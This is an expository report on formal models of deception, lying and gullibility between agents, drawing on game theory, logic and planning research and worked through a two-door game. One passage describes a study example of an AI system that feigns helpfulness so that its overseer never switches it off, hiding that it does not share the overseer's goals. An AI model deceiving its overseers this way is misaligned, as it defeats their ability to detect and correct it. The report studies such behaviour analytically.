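# When one agent should lie to another: formal models of deception, sincerity and gullibility

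## Agents, messages and beliefs: the background and a running example

Economists and artificial intelligence researchers both study deception between agents using formal models. An agent is anything that chooses what to do based on what it believes and wants, such as a car dealer or a bargaining program. In the situation they study, one agent knows something, a second agent is about to act without knowing it, and a false statement by the first would push the second towards an act that the first prefers. Researchers mostly set ethics aside, so when they ask when the first agent should lie, they mean when a false statement would leave it better off than a true one.

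*How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) describes a hotel guest in Palo Alto who expects a morning of about 60 degrees Fahrenheit and hears from a friend, Joe, that it is 45. Joe's weather app may be showing Chicago, or Joe may be a prankster who wants to see the guest walk out into mild air in a coat and hat. The guest has to consider both whether Joe knows the temperature and whether he is saying what he believes before deciding how far to trust the number. Joe's behavior is also evidence, for example if he is pulling on shorts while he talks.

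Joe also has to consider how the guest will respond to his lie. The prank works only if the guest relies on his word when choosing what to wear, so the lie is pointless if the guest checks the temperature first. Even if the prank works, the guest may never believe Joe again after finding out.

### States, payoffs and messages

Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, gives the most basic version of the model. It starts with a randomly chosen state, the fact about the world that matters to the listener's choice. Only the speaker learns the state. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action. Economists call the speaker the sender and the listener the receiver. Each agent receives a payoff, a number that measures how much it likes the outcome.

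Sobel stresses that the payoffs depend on the state and the listener's action, but not on the message. Economists call this cheap talk. A message can affect the speaker's payoff only by changing what the listener does. Sobel also mentions two alternatives. In signalling models, which go back to Michael Spence, the payoffs do depend on the message. In models of verifiable information, the state limits which messages the speaker can send, and in the extreme case the speaker can send only the truth. Under cheap talk, the speaker can send any message, true or false, in any state.

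A message can be false only if it means something. The shared conventions of the language determine its literal meaning, whatever the speaker's motive for sending it. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines lying in terms of these accepted meanings and deception in terms of how the audience interprets the message.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

A belief is a probability distribution over the states. The hotel guest gives some probability to it being 60 degrees outside, a little less to 57 and very little to 45. After Joe's announcement, the guest updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of getting this report in that state, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

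Take two states, left and right, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and a noisy report that is correct 60% of the time whichever state holds. The report comes back "left". Then

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{report "left"}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

The numbers come from Gmytrasiewicz, whose noisy report is the growl of a tiger behind one of two doors. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is behind the left door to 0.69, and seven in a row raise it to 0.94. A growl from the left followed by one from the right returns it to 0.5.

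The same rule covers a message from another agent, but the 60% is much harder to estimate. An engineer can measure how often a sensor errs. How often a speaker says "left" when the truth is "right" depends on both how well informed the speaker is and what it is trying to achieve, so the listener needs a model of the speaker before it can use the rule. Gmytrasiewicz's equations have one term for how accurately the speaker observes the world and another for how its message depends on what it believes. He treats the second as a measure of sincerity. A perfectly informed speaker that lies four times in ten would move the listener's belief by the same amount as an honest one that misperceives the state four times in ten.

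### Types

The technical term for what the listener needs to know about the speaker is the speaker's type. The term comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who used it to deal with an infinite regress. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, what the first does depends on what it thinks the second wants, on what it thinks the second thinks the first wants, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs, finances and information, and proposed to model this uncertainty as a lottery. Before play starts, chance draws a type for each firm, which fixes its costs and resources and how much it knows about its competitor. Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery, and each maximises its expected payoff given those odds.

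This turns an endless chain of guesses about guesses into one probability distribution. *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives the short definition that most courses now use, in which a type encodes all of a player's private information. Joe the well-meaning friend and Joe the prankster are two types of the same speaker, and the guest's doubts about him are represented by a probability for each type.

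The device requires everybody to agree on the odds of the lottery. Harsanyi knew this and extended the theory to players whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another, though most of his paper assumes that they are consistent. That is a strong assumption for a model of deception, because a listener who knows the true proportion of pranksters among its friends is already fairly well protected against being deceived.

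### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A strategy is a plan that gives the speaker a message for every state it might observe, or the listener an action for every message it might hear. Either agent's strategy may include random choices. An agent's best response is a strategy that maximizes its expected payoff, given what it expects the other agent to do.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others' and beliefs follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule. In *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives the conditions for the case where one agent talks and the other acts. Any message the speaker sends in a given state must give it at least as much utility in that state as any other message would. After each message, the listener must take an action that is best given its belief, and it must form that belief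 by applying Bayes' rule to the speaker's actual strategy. If the speaker's strategy never produces some message, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so the theorist has to specify what the listener would believe on hearing it.

An equilibrium of this sort does not depend on what the words mean. Wolitzky shows this by taking any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game and replacing each message with the name of the response it used to produce. The listener learns exactly what it learned before, and neither side has a reason to change its behaviour. To distinguish lies from other messages, a theorist therefore has to add literal meaning to the model, for instance by assuming that some listeners take messages at face value or that some speakers dislike saying what is false.

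### The two-door game

From here on, this report uses a small game, the two-door game, as its test case. The game is original to this report, but its doors come from a standard problem in planning research.

Gold lies behind the left door or the right door, with probability 0.5 for each. The speaker knows which. It names a door, and the literal meaning of naming a door is that the gold is behind it. The listener hears the name and opens one door, and the game is over. The speaker is one of two types, friendly or rival, with these payoffs:

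| The listener opens | Listener | Friendly speaker | Rival speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| the door with the gold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the empty door | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The friendly speaker wants what the listener wants, while the rival wants the opposite, since its payoff and the listener's always add up to 1. The payoffs in the table don't depend on what the speaker says, so this is cheap talk.

If neither player randomizes, the speaker has four strategies. It can name the true door, name the false one, always say "left", or always say "right". The listener also has four. It can open the door it hears, open the other one, always go left, or always go right. The rules do not specify whether the listener knows which type of speaker it faces, whether it considers the speaker's motives, or whether the two will meet again. Each combination of these conditions produces a different game, and the question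 of when a rival should lie has to be answered separately for each.

The two types are the two ends of a scale. Wolitzky notes that Thomas Schelling remarked in 1960 on how differently cheap talk works when interests coincide and when they clash. The cases in between prompted the paper that founded the modern theory. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) studies a better-informed speaker whose interests only partly overlap with the listener's.

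### Planning when the state is hidden

Computer scientists came to the same situation through robotics. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot trying to find its way around an office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of the building but unsure whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. Acting on the single most probable location would then be a mistake, because a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark first.

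A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that must act without seeing the state directly. The designer lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, and the reward for each action in each state. These make up an ordinary Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The POMDP adds observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent keeps a belief about the state, updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and follows a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. The agent can discard its history because a properly computed belief already holds everything in that history that bears on the present state.

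The two doors come from the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to show how such policies behave. A tiger waits behind one door and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can instead give up 1 to listen, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so listening at −1 is far better. When the agent has just one action left, opening a door is worthwhile only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Over an indefinitely long run, the best policy for an agent that starts with no information is to listen until it has heard two more growls on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required lead grows to five.

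Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both. This is convenient for studying lying, because a message is also an action. It leaves the doors as they are but changes what another agent believes. A planner can compare messages with its other actions using the same calculation, but only if its model of the world contains the other agent's beliefs, possibly including that agent's beliefs about the planner.

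### Two ways of asking the question

An ordinary POMDP does not represent those beliefs and treats other agents as noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) adds models of the other agent to the state, so the planner holds probabilities over where the tiger is and over what the other agent believes and wants. In the paper, an agent's type consists of its belief, its possible actions and observations, its rewards and how it weighs future rewards. In settings with several agents, this definition coincides with the one used in the games that Harsanyi introduced.

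They offered this as a complement to equilibrium analysis, which they thought had two problems as a guide to action. First, a game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is everyone driving on the right, so a driver new to the country can't work out which side to use from the equilibria alone. Second, an equilibrium strategy specifies what an agent should do if the others play their parts, but doesn't cover an opponent who deviates. A planner instead predicts what the other agent will do, from whatever evidence it has, and responds to that prediction as well as it can.

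Planning is only as good as its model of the other agent. Someone has to supply that model, and a best response to a badly mistaken one can be a terrible move. Planning also takes a lot of computation, because beliefs about beliefs can nest to any depth. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concede that in general a machine can compute only approximate solutions.

In the two-door example, a game theorist looks for a pair of strategies, one for the speaker and one for the listener, that neither side would want to abandon on learning the other's. A planner takes the rival's role, assigns a probability to each thing the listener might do on hearing "left" or "right", and picks the word with the higher expected payoff. The difference matters more for lying than for most subjects. In equilibrium, the listener's beliefs have to match the speaker's strategy, so the listener can be wrong about a particular message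 but not about how often the speaker lies. A planner may well face a listener that misjudges how often the speaker lies.

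## What counts as lying and what counts as deceiving

When the rival in the two-door game names the empty door and the listener opens it, the rival has both lied and deceived. A rival can also deceive a listener who no longer trusts it without lying. If the rival expects the listener to do the opposite of what it hears, it can send the listener to the empty door by telling the truth. So whether a rival should lie depends partly on what counts as a lie, which philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists have defined in different ways.

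### What makes a statement a lie

Philosophers usually define lying by what the speaker believes and intends. In 1977 Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed that a speaker lies when it asserts something that it believes to be false, or at least not true. To assert something, the speaker must intend the listener to think that the speaker accepts what it says, and must believe that the circumstances justify the listener in thinking so. An actor's lines are not lies on this account, because the audience has no reason to take them as the actor's own views.

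Another philosopher, James Mahon, examined twelve definitions of lying and favored a simpler one, which Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, translated into logic. They write $B_a\sigma$ for "agent $a$ believes the statement $\sigma$", $I_a\sigma$ for "$a$ intends that $\sigma$" and $C_{ab}\sigma$ for "$a$ communicates $\sigma$ to $b$". A lie is then

$$\text{Lie}_{ab}(\sigma) = C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\neg\sigma \wedge I_aB_b\sigma$$

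Agent $a$ lies to agent $b$ when $a$ says $\sigma$ to $b$, believes that $\sigma$ is false, and intends $b$ to believe $\sigma$. The definition does not require $b$ to end up believing $\sigma$. It also does not require $\sigma$ to be false, so a speaker who is wrong about the facts can lie by saying something true.

Mahon noticed that the last condition is too strong for some lies. Suppose a crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and the agent doesn't know he has been found out. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organization. Since the agent is the informant, the boss can't intend him to believe this, only to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues replace the last condition with $I_aB_bB_a\sigma$ for such cases, and Mahon's broader definition accepts either intention. The change brings the definition closer to that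 of Chisholm and Feehan, who also considered what the listener takes the speaker to believe.

Sobel leaves intention out altogether. In his model the speaker observes the state $\theta$, and for each set of states $\Theta_0$ the language has one message, $m_{\Theta_0}$, whose accepted meaning is "the state is in $\Theta_0$". A message $m$ is a lie in state $\theta$ if

$$m = m_{\Theta_0} \quad\text{and}\quad \theta \notin \Theta_0$$

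The message is true if $\theta$ is in $\Theta_0$, and it is the whole truth if $\Theta_0$ contains nothing else. A message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. In the two-door game, "left" is a lie when the gold is on the right, regardless of who is listening or what the speaker hopes to achieve.

A drawback of this simplicity is that irony and jokes usually count as lies. Sobel accepts this and cites some evidence that belief matters more than intention in ordinary usage. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Each feature made people more likely to call the statement a lie, but the four statements they most often called lies were the four that the speaker believed to be false.

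### Bullshit, withholding and half-truths

A speaker can be dishonest without believing that its words are false. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk that is indifferent to the truth, and Sakama and colleagues define it as communicating something on which the speaker has no belief either way:

$$\text{Bullshit}_{ab}(\sigma) = C_{ab}\sigma \wedge \neg B_a\sigma \wedge \neg B_a\neg\sigma$$

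Their example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends stocks without knowing whether they are a good idea. He needs the client to think the advice is based on expertise, but not necessarily to believe it. A salesman on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about wants the customer to believe him, so for this case they add the condition $I_aB_b\sigma$ and call it intentional bullshit. The logician Hans van Ditmarsch gives a similar definition but calls it a bluff. Frankfurt distinguished bluffing from bullshit because a bluffer typically tries to convey something false, while bullshit may happen to be true.

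In the two-door game, a bullshitter is a speaker that names a door without having looked. Sobel's basic model cannot represent such a speaker, because the speaker in his model always knows the state.

Withholding information involves no statement at all. The speaker believes $\sigma$, does not communicate it, and intends the listener not to believe it:

$$\text{Withhold}_{ab}(\sigma) = \neg C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\sigma \wedge I_a\neg B_b\sigma$$

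A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record fits the formula, and so does a householder who refuses to tell a burglar where the valuables are. The formula can't determine whether the silence is wrong, because that depends on whether the speaker owed the listener the information, and the logic has no operator for obligations.

A half-truth combines a true statement with a silence. John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. He doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. He expects her to conclude that his income is stable, which he believes is false. With $\sigma$ for the permanent job and $\delta$ for the stable income, the definition is

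$$\text{HalfTruth}_{ab}(\sigma,\delta) = C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\sigma \wedge I_aB_b\sigma \wedge \neg B_aB_b\delta \wedge B_aB_b(\sigma\rightarrow\delta) \wedge B_a\neg\delta \wedge \neg C_{ab}\neg\delta \wedge I_aB_b\delta$$

John tells Mary about the job, believes what he says and wants her to believe it too. He also believes that the income is not stable, but he keeps that to himself and wants her to think it is. He thinks that she does not yet believe the income is stable but will infer it from what he says about the job. The formula is long because a half-truth works only if the speaker can predict what the listener will infer.

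Sakama and colleagues advise an agent to prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, as long as the gentler method achieves the same objective. If the agent does have to lie, it should tell the smallest lie that works, because a bigger one moves the listener's beliefs further from reality and is more likely to be discovered. These norms partly answer the question of when to lie, but they are not derived from comparing payoffs. They would rarely rule out lying for the rival. Against a trusting listener, a lie earns the rival 1, while silence leaves the listener guessing and earns the rival 0.5 on average, so silence does not achieve the same objective.

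### Three formal definitions of deception

Whether a speaker has lied depends only on the speaker and its words. But Mahon calls "deceive" an achievement verb, meaning that a speaker has deceived someone only if a false belief results. Formal definitions of deception must therefore describe the listener, and they differ over what has to happen to the listener.

Sobel thinks "causing a false belief" is a poor criterion for games. A sensible listener seldom ends up certain of something false, and it nearly always ends up less than certain of the truth. So he compares the belief that a message produces with the belief that some other message would have produced. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for the listener's belief after hearing $m$. The message $m$ is deceptive in state $\theta$ if there is another message $n$, with $\mu(\theta \mid n) > 0$, such that

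$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

where $p$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $\rho$ is a distribution that gives the true state no probability at all. In words, the belief after $m$ is the belief after $n$ diluted with something completely wrong. With only two states this reduces to $\mu(\theta \mid m) < \mu(\theta \mid n)$, so the speaker deceives whenever a different message would have made the listener more confident of the truth.

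A listener with perfectly calibrated beliefs can be the victim. Suppose a speaker always says "right" when the gold is on the right, and says "left" or "right" with equal chance when it is on the left. A listener that knows this strategy and hears "right" gives the left door a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the listener hears "left", it is certain that the gold is behind the left door. So when the gold is there, saying "right" is deceptive, because the listener gives the left door a probability of 1/3 when that probability could have been 1, even though it reasons correctly.

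Lying and deceiving mostly coincide if the listener is gullible. Sobel calls such a listener credulous, meaning that when it hears the state is in $\Theta_0$, it rules out every state outside $\Theta_0$. A lie therefore makes it assign zero probability to the true state, while hearing the whole truth gives it an accurate belief.

Computer scientists have tried to capture the philosophers' notion more directly. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not itself hold. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows for what causes what and what each agent observes. In such a game, a speaker $S$ deceives a target $T$ about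 a proposition $\varphi$ if $S$ intends to bring about $T$'s decision $D_T$, $T$ believes $\varphi$, $\varphi$ is false, and $S$ does not believe $\varphi$. In the notation used for lies above,

$$\text{Deceive}_{ST}(\varphi) = I_S D_T \wedge B_T\varphi \wedge \neg\varphi \wedge \neg B_S\varphi$$

Belief is defined here in terms of behavior. An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as it would if it knew $\varphi$ to be true, and would have acted differently if it had known $\varphi$ to be false.

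Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. In one equilibrium, the army defends whether it is strong or weak, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat, so it never attacks. The enemy behaves exactly as if it knew the army was strong, so it counts as believing that the army is strong, and a weak army has therefore deceived it.

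The third approach, from Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measures deception by its cost to the listener. They argue that the truth of individual statements is the wrong place to look. Nobody can tell the whole truth about a house, and true statements can mislead. A false one can also correct a listener who started out with the wrong idea, or lead it to act more in line with its own goals. Their setting is a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the listener's beliefs and its model of how the speaker talks, which may be mistaken. Regret compares what the listener would have earned on its prior belief $b_L^0$ with what it earns on its updated beliefs $b_L^t$:

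$$\text{Regret}(s,\pi_L,\pi_S)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a_L^t\sim\pi_L(b_L^0)}\big[r_L(s,a_L^t)\big]-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a_S^t\sim\pi_S,\;a_L^t\sim\pi_L(b_L^t)}\big[r_L(s,a_L^t)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $r_L$ is the listener's reward, $a_S$ and $a_L$ are the two agents' actions, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ are their policies. Positive regret means that the listener would have done better never to have met the speaker, and Abdulhai and colleagues then call the speaker deceptive. Negative regret makes it altruistic, and zero makes it neutral. (They print the two sums in the opposite order, which would give helpful speakers the positive score. The order here follows their explanation.)

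### Hard cases in the two-door game

In each case below, the gold is behind the left-hand door, and a listener with no information chooses by tossing a coin, earning 0.5 on average. Two of the cases add something to the game. In the half-truth, the gold was behind the right-hand door yesterday, but somebody has moved it. The rival truthfully says where it was yesterday, and the listener opens that door because it thinks gold rarely moves. In the protective lie, a trap guards whichever door hides the gold, and the listener loses 1 if it opens that door. The listener thinks traps are too unlikely to matter, so a friendly speaker says "right" to keep it away from the trap.

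| Case | Lie by belief and intention | Lie by literal meaning (Sobel) | Deception (Sobel) | Deception (Ward and colleagues) | Regret (Abdulhai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival says "right", hoping for belief; listener ignores it | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Rival says "left"; distrustful listener opens the right door | no | no | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Half-truth about yesterday; listener opens the right door | no | no | yes | yes | 0.5 |
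| Rival stays silent; listener would have believed "left" | no | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Friendly speaker says "right" in error; listener opens the right door | no | no | no | no | 0.5 |
| Friendly speaker says "right" to keep the listener from the trap | yes | yes | yes | yes | −0.5 |
| Friendly speaker says "right"; distrustful listener opens the left door | no | yes | no | no | −0.5 |

The row for the lie that nobody believes is a simplification, because the classification depends on what the rival believes about the listener. If the rival knows that the listener will ignore it, then like the crime boss it can't intend to be believed, so it is lying by Sobel's definition but not by Mahon's. Sobel's test for deception also relies on the speaker's own model of the listener, so a rival that wrongly thinks the listener trusts it is deceiving even though the listener's belief never changes.

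The rival's true statement to a distrustful listener exposes a gap in the logical account. Sakama and colleagues define sincere communication as saying something one believes, so the rival's trick counts as sincere. It isn't a half-truth, because a half-truth requires the speaker to want the listener to believe the true statement, and this rival is relying on the listener to disbelieve it. The definitions of deception cover the case because they depend on what the listener ends up believing.

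In the last row, the speaker uses the same trick to help the listener. The speaker knows that the listener will do the opposite of what it hears, so the speaker names the empty door. This is a lie only under the literal-meaning definition, because the speaker doesn't want the listener to believe what it says.

The definitions disagree about whether silence is deceptive. Under Sobel's definition it is, because the speaker could have told the truth and the listener would have believed it. Regret is zero, because silence leaves the listener's situation unchanged. Under the causal definition, the answer depends on how the listener breaks ties, which should not matter. A listener that tosses a coin does not act as though it knew anything, so it has no false belief. If it always went right when tied, it would act just as it would if it knew that the gold was on the right. It would therefore count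 as believing that, and the rival's silence would be deceptive.

For the honest mistake, the table follows Sobel in using the speaker's belief as the standard. If his formulas used the actual location of the gold instead, the friendly speaker would count as both a liar and a deceiver. Sobel leaves the speaker's errors out of his basic model but notes that a law against lying might need the objective standard. Regret has no term for what the speaker believed, so it does not distinguish the mistake from malice.

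### Intention, and how to read it off a policy

Ward and colleagues require deception to be intentional because a speaker can mislead by accident. In their example, a submarine truthfully signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise on the line garbles the message. The first submarine causes a false belief without meaning to, so it would be odd to accuse it of deception. Excluding honest mistakes takes a separate condition, that the speaker does not believe the claim. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time may make a wrong call and intend the player to believe it, but he is not deceiving the player because he believes the call himself.

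The objection to defining deception by intention is that nobody agrees on what it means for a program to intend anything. A year earlier, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, the same authors had defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022). At an equilibrium, a speaker has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable if the speaker's policy influences the target's decision in a way that would vanish if the target could see the variable. The target must also decide differently from how it would if it could see the variable. In their example, an AI system is equally likely to share its overseer's goals or not. It always behaves helpfully, because the overseer would switch off an unhelpful system. The overseer therefore never switches it off, though it would do so half the time if it could see whether the system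 shared its goals. The definition also covers omissions and deception that is a side effect of some other aim, and Ward and colleagues consider this breadth desirable where safety is critical.

In later work, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues keep intention but define it so that an observer can test for it. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it, even if he knew that it would burn.

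By this test, the rival intended the listener's choice. Saying "right" to a trusting listener earns it 1, and saying "left" would earn it 0. If the listener were certain to open the right-hand door whatever it heard, "left" would also earn 1, so the rival would have no reason to prefer "right". A speaker that doesn't care which door the listener opens but collects 2 from a sponsor for saying "right" misleads the listener without intending to. Under the same guarantee, it would still earn 2 for "right" and 0 for "left". This is no longer cheap talk, because the message itself earns money, which gives the speaker a motive that doesn't depend on the listener's choice.

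The simple test fails for a rival with a sponsor, which has both motives. Saying "right" earns it 3, and guaranteeing the listener's choice raises the value of saying "left" only to 1. Ward and colleagues handle mixed motives by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, when all of them are guaranteed, makes the other action as good. For the sponsored rival, that set contains both the fee and the listener's mistake, so the rival intended both. A further refinement excludes outcomes that occur by chance. A spy who sends false signals does not intend a submarine to enter a minefield on the occasions when the signal never arrives and the submarine goes there anyway. Likewise, a rival does not intentionally cause a listener's wrong choice when the listener ignores the rival and picks wrongly by coin toss.

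The reply to the objection is that intention is a claim about what the agent would do if circumstances changed, which an observer can test by changing them. Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioral reading matches the agent's own reasons if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it finds the best policy again after each change. Their proof doesn't cover agents that fail to adapt. A speaker that says "right" out of fixed habit would keep saying it after the change, so the test would find no intention. That result seems correct for a parrot, but it is harder to accept for a program whose training rewarded the habit because it fooled people. The 2023 paper also notes that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behavior.

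A definition used to decide whom to blame has to include the speaker's intention, but a listener that only wants to know how much to trust a message can ignore it, because a false "right" does the same damage whether the speaker meant to mislead or misread the doors.

### Whether the listener must lose

The protective lie is deception by every definition in the table that looks at beliefs, and altruism by the one that looks at payoffs. The United States Federal Trade Commission sides with payoffs to the extent that a practice must have a material impact on consumers before the commission calls it deceptive. Sobel thinks this suits an agency whose job is to protect consumers, but he keeps harm separate. In his terms a message $m$ is damaging in state $\theta$ if some other message $n$ would have led the listener to a better decision:

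$$U^R(\theta, y(m)) < U^R(\theta, y(n))$$

where $y(m)$ is what the listener does on hearing $m$ and $U^R$ is its payoff. A doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive the patient without damaging her.

In the plain two-door game, the distinction makes little difference. Sobel proves that if exactly one action yields a payoff in each state, and that action differs from state to state, then for every deceptive message there is another that would have left the listener at least as well off. The trap breaks this condition because the best door is now the empty one. Sobel also shows that deception cannot make the listener worse off in an equilibrium where speaker and listener have identical payoffs.

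The trade commission's approach and the regret measure still differ in their baseline. Regret is measured from the listener's prior, a baseline that Sobel considers and rejects. A listener might be so suspicious that any message convinces it that the gold is on the right. If the gold is on the left, every message, including the truth, produces a regret of 0.5, so a speaker that has to say something cannot avoid deceiving. By Sobel's comparison, nobody deceives this listener, since no message would have produced a better belief. But his baseline also counts a speaker as deceptive if it reveals half of what it knows when it could have revealed everything, even if the listener ends up much better informed than before. That is a reasonable standard for a doctor or a financial adviser, but the prior seems fairer for a rival with no duty to help.

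The war game shows how much the baseline matters. With a 90% chance of facing a strong army, the enemy would have held back without any signal, so the weak army's bluff leaves the enemy no worse off than acting on its prior, and regret is zero. But the bluff is deceptive by Sobel's test, because a retreat would have revealed that the army was weak.

Abdulhai and colleagues answer the worry about white lies by letting the designer choose the reward. If $r_L$ measures the accuracy of the listener's belief, the protective lie has positive regret, since the probability that the listener gives to the true door falls from 0.5 to 0. They asked 50 people to rate the deceptiveness of short exchanges on a scale of 1 to 5, in three settings, and correlated the ratings with each version of the measure:

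| Setting | Regret in task reward | Regret in belief | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The belief measure did better than the task-reward measure in all three settings, which supports Sobel's decision to define deception by beliefs and treat harm separately. The combined measure did best, but its weights came from a regression, so its lead is weaker evidence. Outside the house sale the correlations are low, and both versions miss much of what people find deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues raise a case they can't settle, in which a listener's beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate about the things that matter to its decision.

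### Literal meaning when everyone exaggerates

Sobel's definition of lying requires words to have accepted meanings, and Wolitzky's relabeling argument shows that these can't come from a game's equilibrium. A friendly speaker and its listener could swap the words "left" and "right" and still find the gold every time. By the accepted meanings, the speaker would lie in every game but never deceive anyone.

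One possible reply is that the pair has invented a new language, in which the speaker tells the truth. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explores this idea through the example of a predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. Once the prey has adapted, it treats the signal as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, and the signal no longer moves its belief in the wrong direction. The signal may now just mean "mate or predator". The essay also cites an executive, quoted in the book *Moral Mazes*, who wondered whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows that the company lies all the time. It reports that some authors, including Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, accept that such a signal is not deceptive in order to keep a tidy formal definition.

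Sobel's definitions avoid some of this difficulty by testing for lying and deceiving separately. Accepted meaning comes from the wider community of speakers, not the game, so the executive's statements are still lies. Whether they deceive depends on what else he could have said. If a plain admission would have left his audience better informed, he deceives them whenever the claim is false, however well they have learned to discount what he says. If they would believe nothing he said, he deceives nobody. The predator likewise deceives if it has another signal that would give it away.

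This works as long as the wider community keeps the meaning fixed, but it is harder to apply when the whole community inflates its language, as in letters of recommendation. Sobel treats inflated praise as lying without deception when readers fully expect and discount it, and some models predict this kind of inflation in equilibrium. One could also say that "outstanding" has come to mean "good", in which case the letters are honest. The formulas cannot distinguish these descriptions, because the reader ends up with the same belief under both. Under either description, a referee who calls a good candidate "good" when every other referee would write "outstanding" misleads the reader into thinking that the candidate is mediocre.

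## When both sides are strategic: why lies lose their force

Suppose both players in the two-door game are strategic, so each maximizes its own expected payoff and knows that the other does the same. Suppose also that the listener knows which type of speaker it faces.

### A known friend and a known rival

If the speaker is a friend, telling the truth is an equilibrium. The friend names the door with the gold, the listener opens the named door, and both earn 1, the highest possible payoff.

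But the pair could also get stuck in a worse equilibrium. The friend says "left" wherever the gold is, and the listener ignores the message and tosses a coin. Each earns 0.5 on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the friend can't influence a listener who ignores the message and the listener can't learn from a message that never changes. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies its counterpart in reinforcement learning (training programs by reward) as a communication channel that the agents ignore.

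If the speaker is a rival, the only equilibrium is babbling. If the rival always lies, a listener that knows this opens the other door and finds the gold every time, so the rival would do better to tell the truth. But if the rival always tells the truth, the listener should believe it, and then the rival would do better to lie. Mixing lies with truths doesn't help unless the mix is even. If the rival lies 60% of the time in each state, the listener does the opposite of what it hears and is right 60% of the time.

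To cover every possible pattern, let $p$ be the probability that the rival says "left" when the gold is on the left, and $q$ the probability that it says "left" when the gold is on the right. After hearing "left", the listener gives the left door a probability of

$$\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p + 0.5\,q} = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If $p$ is greater than $q$, each word is evidence for the door it names, so the listener opens that door. A rival that sees gold on the left should then always say "right", which makes $p$ zero and contradicts the assumption. If $p$ is less than $q$, the listener opens the other door. A rival that sees gold on the left should then always say "left", which makes $p$ equal to 1 and again contradicts the assumption. So $p$ must equal $q$, which means each word is equally likely in both states and the listener's belief stays at 0.5. The listener must also respond the same way to both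 words, or the rival would exploit the difference.

In any such equilibrium, the rival lies with probability $1-p$ when the gold is on the left and $p$ when it is on the right, so on average half of the rival's statements are lies by their literal meaning. But none of them deceives the listener, who finds the gold half the time. The rival would have earned the same by telling the truth.

### Why the listener is not misled on average

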